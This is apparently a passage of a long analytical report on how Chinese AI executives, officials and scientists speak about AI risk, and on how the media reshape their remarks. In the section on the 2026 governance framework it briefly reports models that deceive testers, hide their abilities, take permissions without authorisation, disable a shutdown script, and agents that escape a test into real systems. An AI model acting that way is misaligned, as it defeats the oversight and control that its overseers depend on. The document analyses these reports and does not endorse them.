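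Tang Jie's remark that the gap with the United States "may actually be widening" is better evidence of what he thought than a statement lawyers would have required. Zhipu's shares had risen by 36 percent since their debut two days earlier, so he had something to lose by saying it. If he was hoping for more chips, he could have asked for them without suggesting that the gap was growing.

His remark, however, was about how capable Chinese models were, not whether he thinks they are dangerous. A statement about danger that would be equally damaging to business is a chief executive telling new investors that his own company's agent had broken out of a test. Liang Wenfeng came closer to that when he put his name to a DeepSeek paper calling the behaviour of agents "untrustworthy", but he was writing for researchers, so the statement was unlikely to lose the company orders.

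## What the Chinese state encourages and discourages executives from saying

Chinese executives also have to think about the government, which licenses AI services, buys a lot of software and can stop a company from selling shares. The state itself now warns about one of the worst dangers, that people could lose control of AI, so an executive who does the same is agreeing with Xi Jinping. Calling for a halt to AI development would be riskier, because it would contradict national policy.

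### Development and security together

The official line is that development and *anquan* (safety or security) go together. In July 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), delivered at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, called AI a fine steed that should gallop "with both speed and stability". In August, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs compared development and security to the two wings of a bird and said that without security there would be no development.

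These images don't help an official decide what to do when speed and stability conflict. Neither does TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the latest version of China's main risk guidelines. In one long sentence, the framework gives development and *anquan* equal weight, calls innovation the "first priority", and makes preventing risk both its starting point and its goal. Someone could quote that sentence to support either hurrying a product to market or holding it back.

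Executives often repeat the official line that regulation and development should stay in balance. Robin Li of Baidu did so in 2023, and Eric Xu of Huawei said much the same in September 2026. Such remarks are very weak evidence of what an executive believes, since one who disagreed would probably say the same thing.

### What the state says about loss of control

In Shanghai, Xi called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He said governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (*shikong*). In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that this was his first known mention of *shikong* in relation to AI. In January he had raised the idea at a Politburo study session about future technologies in general.

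Arcesati doubts that China's leaders mean quite the same thing by "controllable" as Western safety researchers do. The word has long been common in Chinese AI policy, where it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay published in the Party's main theoretical journal the day before the speech suggested an even wider meaning, in which people keep their own judgement and power in the age of AI.

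The new framework is more specific. A national standards committee, TC260, drafted it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and released it on September 14, 2026. Research institutes and companies helped, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework calls for prompt action against risks to human survival and development ("人类生存发展"). It also states that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should be alert to whether its speed and direction will exceed their ability to foresee and control it.

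TC260 says a model might depart from its instructions to reach a goal by taking permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceiving its testers, hiding its real abilities or refusing a user's orders. It cites industry reports of a model that disabled the script meant to shut it down, and of models that escaped a test and broke into real systems outside. The second example seems to describe OpenAI's agents in July. TC260 adds that an agent with a legitimate task might launch a computer attack without being told to.

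Zhou Hongyi of 360 told TMTPost that a strong enough goal would override an agent's moral training. A state standards committee had published most of this warning a month earlier, so it was less daring than it sounds to a foreigner.

The state's interest in the subject also began before 2026. The first framework, from September 2024, said it could not be ruled out that a future AI would obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The version released a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle. Executives have therefore been able to use official wording about these risks for at least two years.

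Loss of control is only one of many risks in the 2026 framework, which also covers biased training data, leaks of personal information, and foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips and software. Beijing treats human extinction as one more policy problem to manage, according to La Opinión's *Cuál es la visión de China sobre los peligros*. An executive who talked only about loss of control would depart from the official emphasis, even if everything they said matched the framework.

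Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, attributes the change to the progress of Chinese models. Lu says officials treated the dangers of general-purpose models as distant while Chinese models lagged, but talk about safety more now that those models are approaching the frontier, partly because China wants other countries to accept it as a leader. If Lu is right, Chinese officials think their country's models are closer to being dangerous than Xu does.

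### The reply to the call for a slowdown

The foreign ministry answered Dario Amodei's September call for a slowdown twice in two days. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) quotes the spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying on Monday, September 14, that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. Forbes BiH's *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja* notes that he did not directly address the proposal to slow down.

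He was milder on Tuesday. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported him as saying that AI was developing so fast that governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", and that no single country or company could solve the problem alone.

The two answers are consistent because the questions were different. Monday's was about an essay's proposal that Washington hold back Chinese AI, while Tuesday's was about the dangers that American researchers had described. Guo objected to the essay's plan for China but accepted much of the worry behind it. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had just published his own warning, but the models he named as threats to China's critical infrastructure, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, were both American.

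Neither reply contains a refusal to slow down. The evidence that a halt would depart from policy comes from other sources, such as the framework's "first priority" and the state plan for 90 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2030. In the BBC article that La Opinión carried, Shaoshan Liu, who directs an AI institute in Shenzhen, said Beijing is trying to balance the industry's growth with its risks. He called this very different from saying that the technology must stop advancing.

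Executives can apparently talk about the dangers of AI, but calling for a halt would be risky. This is an inference from policy, and at least one case doesn't fit it well. Zhang Peng of Zhipu signed the call to ban superintelligence in October 2025, and three months later his company sold shares in Hong Kong, which required clearance from mainland regulators. They may have tolerated his signature because the ban would not have stopped anything Zhipu was doing. A call to pause next year's models would be a much better test of what the state tolerates, but no Chinese chief executive has made one.

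### Seats, licences and contracts

The Communist Party has the final say over who sits on the CPPCC, the advisory body to which Zhou belongs. Zhou kept his seat when the current five-year term began in March 2023, but Li lost the one he had held for ten years, and Pony Ma of Tencent left the national legislature. The authorities don't explain such choices, so it would be rash to attribute either departure to anything the men had said.

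If the seat had been keeping Li quiet about AI's dangers, he could have spoken more freely without it. Two months later, in Tianjin, he said that stagnation was the greatest danger. But he still needed regulators to clear Baidu's Ernie Bot for the general public. Baidu had launched it with limited access in March 2023 and could not open it to everyone until the end of August.

Rules that took effect that month require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The assessment covers the model's output, and no rule governs what the company's chief executive says. But few executives waiting for a licence will start a dispute with the office that issues it.

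State contracts matter most to Zhou, since government bodies are among the biggest buyers of network security. Official concern about agents also creates work for companies like his. Since May 2026, official guidelines have required developers to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. 360 could help customers meet each new requirement, so Zhou has both political encouragement and a commercial incentive to talk about the dangers of agents.

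Some limits apply to people or companies rather than topics. Beijing reportedly ordered DeepSeek, for example, to get approval before talking to the media. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States, partly because they feared the travelers would reveal confidential information. Such limits help explain why foreigners hear so little from Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder. They would keep him from making reassuring statements as well as alarming ones, so they don't show that he is hiding an alarming opinion.

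### Zhou's proposals at the Two Sessions

CPPCC members' proposals go to government departments for a reply. A member who thought all work on frontier models should stop would have trouble finding a department to send that proposal to.

Zhou's suggestions fit the procedure well. At the 2025 Two Sessions, he asked regulators to tolerate AI's minor errors and give companies time to correct them. In March 2026, the month of the next Two Sessions, he made three suggestions that would also have helped AI spread.

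He got something close to his first wish in the 2026 framework, where TC260 promises new technologies room to make and correct errors through "sandbox" schemes, in which regulators let companies experiment under supervision. Li had asked for much the same in 2023. This evidence doesn't show that either man was responsible, because Chinese officials had long used the same phrase about other reforms. Companies also helped to draft the framework, so similarities between its wording and an executive's don't show who influenced whom.

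Zhou's suggestions of March 2026 were much more optimistic than his October interview, in which he called loss of control certain. He may voice his fears in interviews and keep to practical requests in Beijing, or the July incident at OpenAI may have changed his mind. His proposals at the Two Sessions in March 2027 should help show which explanation is better. If he proposes limits on what agents may do, the incident is the better explanation. If he asks only for more agents, it is more likely that he changes his message to suit the venue.

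### Jack Ma's speech of October 2020

Jack Ma is the usual example of what can happen to a Chinese executive who speaks too freely. On October 24, 2020, he told a financial conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality and that regulators were managing new technology with old methods. He compared the Basel accords, the international rules on bank capital, to a club for old people. Ant Group, the payments and lending company he controlled, was days away from selling more than $34 billion of shares. Regulators summoned him on November 2, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the sale the next day. He did not appear in public again until January. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan.

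The timing makes it likely that the speech mattered, but the regulators had other reasons to act. Ant arranged a huge volume of consumer loans and kept only about 2 percent of them on its own books, so banks would have borne most of the losses. On the day they summoned Ma, the regulators also published draft rules for online lending, which they had almost certainly begun work on before his speech nine days earlier. Perhaps Ant would have run into trouble anyway, and the speech made it come sooner and do more damage.

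Ma's case is also a poor guide to what would happen to someone who warned about AI. Ma was talking about finance, and he complained that regulators worried too much about risk. A founder who says that agents may escape control is telling regulators that they are right to worry. If the episode holds a lesson, it is that executives should avoid mocking officials just when they need their permission. That should discourage calls for lighter rules at least as much as warnings of danger.

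Executives still ask for lighter rules, though their tone may have changed after 2020. Li made such a request at the APEC business summit in November 2026, the day before Xi addressed it, but he was polite and named no regulator. Ma's disgrace was not permanent, since he attended Xi's meeting with private business leaders in February 2025.

Other executives, though, may be influenced less by the true cause than by what they believe it was. An executive who thinks Ma lost his share sale because of one speech will be careful even if the regulators had decided months earlier. A speech about AI risk rarely benefits a company much, so even a small chance of a large punishment is a good reason not to give one.

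### Scientists under the same state

Chinese scientists have spoken publicly about the worst dangers of AI even though many of them work at state institutions, which is evidence that fear of the state doesn't keep people from naming those dangers. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI risked causing human extinction in both the short and the long term. He also signed that year's pause letter, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements compiled by an American institute that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence.

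None of this seems to have hurt Zeng's standing. He helps lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country abroad. Another of its leaders, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people.

Huang Tiejun, who chairs the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also signed the pause letter. By 2025 he preferred stronger defences, saying that one should build better shields rather than blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three leading Chinese researchers. Gao Wen, who advises the government on AI strategy, rejected a slowdown in December 2026 but wanted restrictions on systems that could rewrite their own goals. Huang and Gao had co-authored a 2021 paper on the dangers of AGI, though they later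 took different positions on a pause.

The pause letter is weaker evidence of the Chinese state's tolerance than it looks. It covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, and no Chinese laboratory had one in March 2023. Zeng and Huang were in effect asking Americans to stop, which would have given Chinese companies time to catch up. A pause in late 2026 would also restrict Chinese companies. In April 2026 Zeng told a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough, which is a strong warning but not a call for Chinese laboratories to halt.

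*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* also notes that prudent people in China avoid contradicting Party guidelines, and that some repeat a message on instruction. But experts can speak fairly freely until the leadership settles on an opinion, and what they choose to say then is some guide to what they think. Most of the remarks the essay discusses were made in Chinese to Chinese audiences, so they were probably not a show for foreigners.

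By this reasoning, early warnings are better evidence of what an executive believes than late ones. Zhou said in February 2023 that ChatGPT might develop self-awareness that threatened humanity. The first framework didn't mention anything similar until 19 months later, so he wasn't copying it. When Fang Rong of ZTE said at Wuzhen in November 2026 that AI needs a seat belt, the president, the premier and the internet regulator had already said similar things.

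Scientists have interests too. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines while the machines' intelligence was still rudimentary, is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells protection for AI systems. But most scientists don't have a model to sell, and they benefit from a reputation for foresight. This suggests business interests explain some of the difference between what scientists and executives say. The state could also explain some of it, if officials watch an executive with 400 million users more closely than a professor.

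### The 2024 study of American and Chinese statements

In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements from the United States and China. For China, they first searched for the usual Chinese term for AGI, then used the results to find more search terms, such as those for "existential risk" and "alignment". They gave priority to officials and to academics at leading institutions that advise the government, and Durgin translated statements that had no English version. For the United States, they focused on policymakers and on testimony to government bodies.

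They found experts in both countries worried about AGI, intelligence explosions and systems that escape human control. In one paper they quote, computer scientists at Peking University write that the default result of an intelligence explosion "will inevitably be catastrophic". They describe the Chinese scholars who worry about existential risk as an influential minority. The clearest difference was the concern in Chinese sources about AI producing content that violates "core Socialist values".

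The study shows that such concern exists in China, which some foreigners had doubted. It can't show how common that concern is, because Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and left out the debate over whether those risks are likely. Someone who searched only for Chinese statements dismissing the danger could also find enough to fill a paper. Wasil and Durgin say that their method was subjective and that they know nothing of private discussions.

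It also says little about executives. The American quotations include one from Amodei, a chief executive, but the Chinese ones come from academics, official standards and government initiatives. The closest to an exception is Ya-Qin Zhang, who was Baidu's president until 2019 and by 2023 directed an institute at Tsinghua. He compared AI to nuclear technology and said it might have been best never to discover uranium. In 2023 Li, his former boss, was saying the greatest danger was to stop inventing. Zhang may have become franker after he left the company, or the two may never have agreed.

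### Conviction, prudence or lack of interest

Executives who say little about the gravest dangers may think those dangers remote, may be afraid to discuss them, or may not have given them much thought. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | What one would expect to find | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction | The same opinion in private, and after leaving the company | Robin Li, who has put stagnation above other dangers since 2023 |
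| Political prudence | More concern in private than in public, and franker remarks once officials have spoken | Liang Wenfeng, silent in public but co-author of a paper calling agents' behaviour "untrustworthy" |
| Lack of interest | No private concern either, and little money or staff for the problem | None clear; Alibaba's leaders rarely mention extreme risks, but its researchers study reward hacking |

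The second half of 2026 offers a rough test of whether caution had kept executives quiet about loss of control. Xi's speech and the new framework made the subject safer to mention, so cautious executives should have begun to talk about it. Eddie Wu of Alibaba gave his speech on machine thinking eight days after the framework came out, and Yicai Global's account of it mentions no dangers. Li told APEC two months later that faster progress might bring risks, but named none. For these two men, fear of naming the danger looks like a poor explanation. They may sincerely doubt the danger, have little interest in it, or have been focused on selling something that day.

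The test is rough because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the same month as Xi's speech. If more executives had begun to talk about loss of control, it would have been hard to tell which event prompted them. Silence is easier to interpret, since both events should have encouraged them to speak.

For Liang, lack of interest is the least likely of the three explanations, because his company has studied how its agents misbehave and paid Concordia AI to assess one of its models. He may think the danger is manageable, or he may be obeying instructions about the media. His public record doesn't show which. La Opinión names nine Chinese AI companies, including Tencent, Baidu and DeepSeek, that did not respond to questions, but their silence would be expected under all three explanations.

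Conviction is also hard to separate from self-interest, because people tend to believe what suits them. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, argues that countries and companies define AI risk in ways that favour their own strengths, choosing the story first and working out the technical threat afterwards. This seems too strong as a general rule, since OpenAI did not choose to have its agents break into another company. But it is a fair warning about Li, who could have come to believe sincerely that the main danger is too little AI because that belief was convenient.

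It is even harder to tell from public statements whether executives want a pause in AI development. An executive who thinks a pause would be a mistake won't ask for one, and neither will an executive who privately wants one but is afraid to contradict policy. Internal documents would help, as would testimony from people who have left their posts, if they say something they never said while in them.

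A change in policy would help most in telling which executives oppose a slowdown out of conviction and which out of prudence. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that China and the United States agreed to hold talks on AI after Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Ilaria Carrozza of the Peace Research Institute Oslo told the BBC that the two sides were unlikely to agree to anything that limits the speed of development. If they did, executives who opposed a slowdown out of conviction would object or at least keep quiet, while those who had only been prudent would probably soon say they supported it.

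## How far the statements travel in the media

Most people read only one sentence of an executive's speech, in a headline, often in translation and sometimes weeks later. The wording can change before it reaches them, as it did with Robin Li's forecast in May 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away, Eric Xu's suggestion in September 2026 that Chinese developers speed up, and Zhou Hongyi's claim in October 2026 that AI is certain to escape control.

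### Robin Li in Paris

Li, the head of Baidu, made his forecast on May 22, 2024, during a half-hour conversation with Maurice Lévy of the French advertising group Publicis at the VivaTech fair in Paris. NBC Bay Area carried a CNBC report that quotes the forecast in full, along with Li's definition of AGI and his admission that "we don't know" how to reach it.

CNBC's headline was less precise. As reproduced on the website of the Mammoth Times, a local American paper, it reads "Elon Musk predicts smarter-than-humans AI in 2 years" and continues "The CEO of China's Baidu says it's 10 years away". Leaving out "more than" turns Li's minimum into a prediction of about 2034, when his statement would also fit 2035 or 2080. The headline also refers to smarter-than-human AI, while Li was talking about AI as smart as a human, or sometimes smarter. A reader could therefore suppose that he expected human-level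 AI in less than ten years.

The Mammoth Times page has one more sentence, which restores "more than". But it leaves out both the definition and the admission, so its readers couldn't tell how little Li claimed to know.

Other outlets reported different parts of the conversation. China Daily's *Baidu CEO talks AI at 2024 VivaTech* (2024) began with Chinese companies' interest in applications and left out the AGI forecast, but kept Li's complaint that AI was not improving fast enough. Several others treated this complaint as the main news, including Pandaily in *Baidu CEO Robin Li Calls for Increased Pace of AI Development*, KrASIA in *Baidu CEO Robin Li urges faster AI development at Paris tech event* (2024), and Yicai Global.

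These outlets may not have chosen independently which part of the talk to report. China Daily and Geospatial World's *‘AI Is Not Improving Fast Enough’, says Baidu CEO* both introduce the complaint with the words "Talking of his desire to see the pace of AI improvement increase". Baidu also supplied KrASIA's photograph. Some of the reporters were probably working from a text that Baidu had sent them, in which case the company helped decide which part was reported most widely. Geospatial World's long account includes the forecast but not the admission that nobody knows the route.

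Smaller sites altered Li's forecast further. BitDegree's *Artificial General Intelligence Still a Distant Dream, Says Baidu's Robin Li* (2024) presented it as an answer to people who worry that AGI could endanger humanity. In CNBC's account, Li estimated when AGI would arrive and did not discuss whether it would be safe.

TechBullion seems to have reworded the CNBC report rather badly. CNBC reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI had said AGI could be developed fairly soon, which TechBullion changed to AGI research possibly beginning fairly soon. It also changed Musk's prediction of AGI by 2026 to a prediction that artificial intelligence would be "accessible" by then, although AI was already accessible. It left Li's forecast almost unchanged because it was a direct quotation.

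### Eric Xu in Shanghai

Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, spoke to reporters on September 17, 2026. In the quotations that Reuters published, he says "maybe" three times and "may" once before reaching his conclusion about speeding up, then calls for a balance between developing AI and managing its risks. A Bangladeshi news site had posted the Reuters report, *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026), by 19:06 Shanghai time.

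A mainland finance site had published its own version half an hour earlier, CFi.CN's *华为徐直军：中国AI尚未感知前沿风险 需加速追赶* (2026). It follows the order of the Reuters report closely without naming Reuters, so its writer was probably working from an earlier copy. The Hong Kong agency etnet covered the remark the next day. Two mainland technology sites, ITHome and 快科技 (Kuai Keji), returned to it in October, the second in *美国巨头们呼吁放缓AI开发* (快科技, 2026). The sentence about speed changed as follows:

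| Date | Outlet | What Chinese developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| September 17 | Reuters, in The Standard | "maybe" they "may need to speed up their pace" |
| September 17 | New York Post, according to Stan | They must speed up |
| September 17 | CFi.CN | They need to speed up; "only in this way" (只有这样) can they advance the technology and control its risks |
| September 18 | etnet | The same, almost word for word |
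| October 7 | ITHome | They need to speed up |
| October 8 | 快科技 | Their top priority is to catch up faster |

The phrase "only in this way" in CFi.CN's report doesn't appear among the remarks Reuters quoted, and it changes the argument. Xu suggested that faster development might let Chinese companies notice the risks, but in CFi.CN's version it is the only way to control them. Etnet probably copied the sentence, so someone who read both reports might wrongly think that two outlets had heard him say it.

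In Taiwan, UDN also attributed a motive to Xu in the headline "避免美維持優勢 華為籲陸加快AI開發步伐" (roughly, "To stop the US keeping its lead, Huawei urges the mainland to speed up AI development"). But the article attributes the argument about the American lead to Chinese researchers and state media. That argument probably came from a passage that Reuters added when it updated its report. The French version, *L'IA chinoise n'est pas assez performante pour détecter les risques* (Hall, Che and Baptista), includes a note about the addition, and The Standard's copy lacks the passage.

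UDN ran nearly the same text under a second headline, which said it was not yet time to brake. The overseas Chinese newspaper 世界新聞網 also ran the text and added a summary and a list of questions and answers. These additions describe Xu as seeing no need to slow down over safety worries and warning that excessive caution could lead to missed breakthroughs, but the article itself doesn't quote him saying either.

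The French version, labelled as a machine translation, keeps Xu's hedges in the text but drops them from the headline, which puts "Chinese AI isn't good enough to detect the risks of rogue AI" in quotation marks as if they were Xu's words. Xu was talking about what developers can perceive, not what their models can detect.

Some outlets kept much more of what Xu said. *AI危機丨華為* (信報, 2026), from the Hong Kong Economic Journal, included his hedges and his call for balance. It also reported him saying that all entrepreneurs want China and the United States to coexist peacefully, without government interference in the market.

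On October 5 Huawei published its own record of the session, and ITHome reported it two days later. In this version, after saying that Chinese developers need to reach the level at which they can feel the risks, Xu adds that they may then feel the same as the leading American companies. The September reports, including the one from Reuters, omit this addition. Since the question was about American calls for a slowdown, he seems to have allowed that Chinese companies might one day want one too.

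ITHome's headline introduced a different mistake. According to the headline, Xu said that Chinese models are weaker and so need to speed up, but in the article he said that the Chinese market's sense of AI risk may be weaker. The Chinese wording may also not be quite his own. He refers to the "complexity" (复杂程度) of American models where "sophistication" would make more sense, which suggests that somebody translated the passage from English.

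The portal Phoenix carried ITHome's article the same afternoon, and 快科技 published a rewrite a day later. The rewrite described Amodei's essay as recent and said Xu's answer came just as the American companies were backing it. It did not mention that Xu had spoken three weeks earlier. It also replaced "may" with "naturally" in the passage about coming to feel as the Americans do, and reported that many unnamed commentators thought it more realistic for China to catch up first and discuss risk controls later.

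### Zhou Hongyi's interview

The first change to Zhou's remark appeared on the page that published it. TMTPost published its interview with Zhou, the founder of 360, at 12:48 on October 14, 2026, and opened the page with a bold quotation: "AI失控是一个确定性的事，不可避免" ("AI's escape from control is a certainty and can't be avoided").

That sentence begins the same way in the transcript but ends differently. Zhou says loss of control is certain and the only question is how much harm it does. He uses "can't be avoided" later, and only about goal-driven failures. An editor seems to have joined the two passages, but TMTPost notes that it trimmed the transcript, so Zhou may have said the sentence as printed. Either way, the quotation omits the question of harm, which he played down later in the interview.

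It also doesn't indicate that he uses *shikong* in his own sense. The host asked him about that sense after telling him that his conclusion had shocked everyone.

Seventeen minutes later, TMTPost's account posted the interview on the portal NetEase, with the same quotation at the top. Someone searching for Zhou's claim would then find it on two well-known sites, although only one publisher had interviewed him.

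### An article written by a program

On November 12, Sina's finance site carried an article about Zhou from an account called 数码选购课 (roughly "lessons in buying gadgets"). It begins with what Zhou said "recently" (最近) about having no time to brake. The date, headline and metaphor are new. It ends with a notice that AI generated the text from public information.

The article gives no date or place for Zhou's statement. He may have given a talk in early November, but much of the content was already public. He had contrasted models with agents in July, as 界面 reported, and again in October. In October he also talked about brakes, but only to criticise American companies. A program could have assembled a new warning from these remarks.

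The article also makes Zhou sound calmer. It leaves out his claim that loss of control is certain, and it ends by saying that AI will remain humanity's tool, however fast it runs, if people keep firm control of it. In October he had called AI a "species" instead. Just before that ending, the article recommends 360's "sovereign AI operating system", which is supposed to let customers slow or stop the AI themselves.

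This kind of article can mislead anyone counting how often an executive raises a danger. Suppose Zhou gives one interview, the publisher runs it and reposts it on three portals, and programs turn it into six more articles over the next month. A search then finds ten articles with different dates, which look like a campaign even though he gave only one interview. The six rewrites are also poor evidence of what he said in it.

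### How a remark reaches its audience

Li's argument about stagnation reached English readers through a six-page gallery of remarks by technology executives at a conference in Tianjin, which Ma compiled for China Daily in May 2023. The heading on Li's page is about AI creating jobs and driving progress. The page paraphrases the stagnation argument in one sentence and includes neither the rest of the speech nor any reply. Such a gallery is useful for finding out what an executive wanted to announce, but it doesn't give readers enough to judge the argument.

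Technology sites such as TMTPost and ITHome supply much of the longer text in Chinese, which portals then republish. Phoenix carried the two October articles about Xu through a service that lets outside accounts upload their own material, with a notice beneath each article that the portal only provides storage. ITHome presumably checks what it uploads, but an account that posts machine-written text may not, and their articles can look much alike on the portal.

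Executives can reach the public through short video and Weibo without a publisher, as Zhou did when he warned about OpenClaw and when he answered the 2023 pause letter. Weibo also ranks trending topics, each of which has to fit into a short phrase. "Loss of control is certain" fits easily, but it leaves no room for the speaker to add that the problem is probably not very serious today, or that he means something slightly different by the term.

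Remarks spread abroad mainly through foreign news agencies. Papers in Hong Kong and Taiwan, a French finance site and a Bangladeshi news site all relied on Reuters for Xu's words. Few of their readers would have seen any part of the session that Reuters left out, so the agency's choice of quotations matters more than any one newspaper's headline.

Overseas Chinese papers also take stories from the mainland press. In March 2026 世界新聞網 relayed a report by The Paper, a Shanghai news site. Zhou said in the report that ten billion "lobster" agents might appear in the next few years, but the headline used "will" (將) instead of "might".

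### What is known about the size of the audience

Hardly anything is known about how many people these three remarks reached. The reports of them include no follower counts, Weibo topic views or video plays. TMTPost's page for Zhou's interview doesn't give a number of readers. UDN's two articles on Xu each show zero comments, but people may have read them without commenting.

Even a news page's popularity rankings can be useless for measuring how far a statement travels. One of the most popular stories Sina lists beside its November 2026 article about Zhou is about who killed Kim Jong-nam, the North Korean leader's half-brother, who died in February 2017.

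View counts would be a limited guide to how far a statement travels, because a view usually means only that a screen displayed the item. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Weibo topic about Zhou's warning had 100 million views. If each person saw it four times, it reached 25 million people. If one in ten of them read past the headline, 2.5 million could have come across his qualifications. The count would be the same whether they agreed with him, thought he was selling antivirus software or shared the post to make fun of it. Follower counts measure attention even less well, since they include people who followed him years ago for other reasons and no longer look at his posts.

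There doesn't seem to be a survey on whether any of the three remarks persuaded people. Finding out would require asking them, ideally before and after they heard the remark.

A content analysis could show how Chinese journalists cover AI. Researchers would take a random sample of articles from a fixed period and record whether each one mentions a danger, which danger, and whether it quotes an executive, an official or a scientist. No published analysis appears to do this for the executives' warnings. Without one, nobody can say whether Zhou's warnings are a large or tiny part of Chinese AI news.

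In a sample of twelve reports of Xu's remark, published in English, French and Chinese between September 17 and October 8, no headline mentions balancing development against risk, although the text of at least eleven reports does. Six or seven headlines are about going faster, depending on which of The Next Web's two headlines one counts. The sample is very small and isn't random, and several of the articles copy one another. But it suggests that mainly people who read past the headline learned that Xu had asked for balance.

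### Which remarks cross from one language to another

Foreign outlets may prefer remarks that bear on China's rivalry with the United States. CNBC's coverage of the Paris talk fits this pattern, since it compared Li's forecast with Musk's. Campbell's (2026) interview with Li for TIME also fits. According to its abstract, Li contrasts China's practical AI policy with America's "Manhattan Project" approach to AGI, but also acknowledges concerns that the two countries share.

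Chinese outlets also emphasize the rivalry. China Daily's report from Paris opens with the difference between China and Western countries, and ITHome and 快科技 both put the American call for a slowdown in their headlines about Xu. In September, the Singapore columnist 黄伟曼 (2026) noted in *AI“养虎为患”论的“虎”是谁？* that some commentators in the Chinese discussion were treating the argument over the speed of AI development as part of a "new AI cold war". The Paris talk suggests a narrower difference. CNBC presented the rivalry as a disagreement about when AGI would arrive, while China Daily presented it as a difference in what companies build and left AGI out.

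English compilations made to show Chinese concern have a different bias. The memo MIRI published in April 2026, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, is a good test because its purpose is clear from its title. By a rough count, six of its eleven entries mention extinction, existential risk or AI beyond human control. In one of these, the scientist Zeng Yi says that a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants. Most of the others are about cooperation, such as Premier Li Qiang's call for a global framework. The compilers picked alarming remarks, but they were also looking for willingness to negotiate.

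None of the eleven entries in MIRI's memo quotes a company executive, though some executives would have suited it. Zhang Peng of Zhipu, for example, had signed the call to ban superintelligence six months earlier. MIRI may have left executives out because the memo is about governments and a founder can't negotiate for China, which is a sensible reason. But the omission also means readers don't see Li's opinion that stagnation is the greater danger. Even if both collections quoted everyone accurately, someone who read only the memo would expect China's technology leaders to be frightened, while someone who saw only China Daily's gallery would expect them to be cheerful.

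Chinese readers also get selective accounts of their own country, sometimes from Americans. ITHome ended its October 7 article about Xu with remarks by Jensen Huang, head of the American chipmaker Nvidia, who said that nobody in China talks about AI doom or catastrophe. But Xi Jinping had called in July for measures to stop AI from escaping control, and TMTPost published Zhou's interview a week after ITHome's article.
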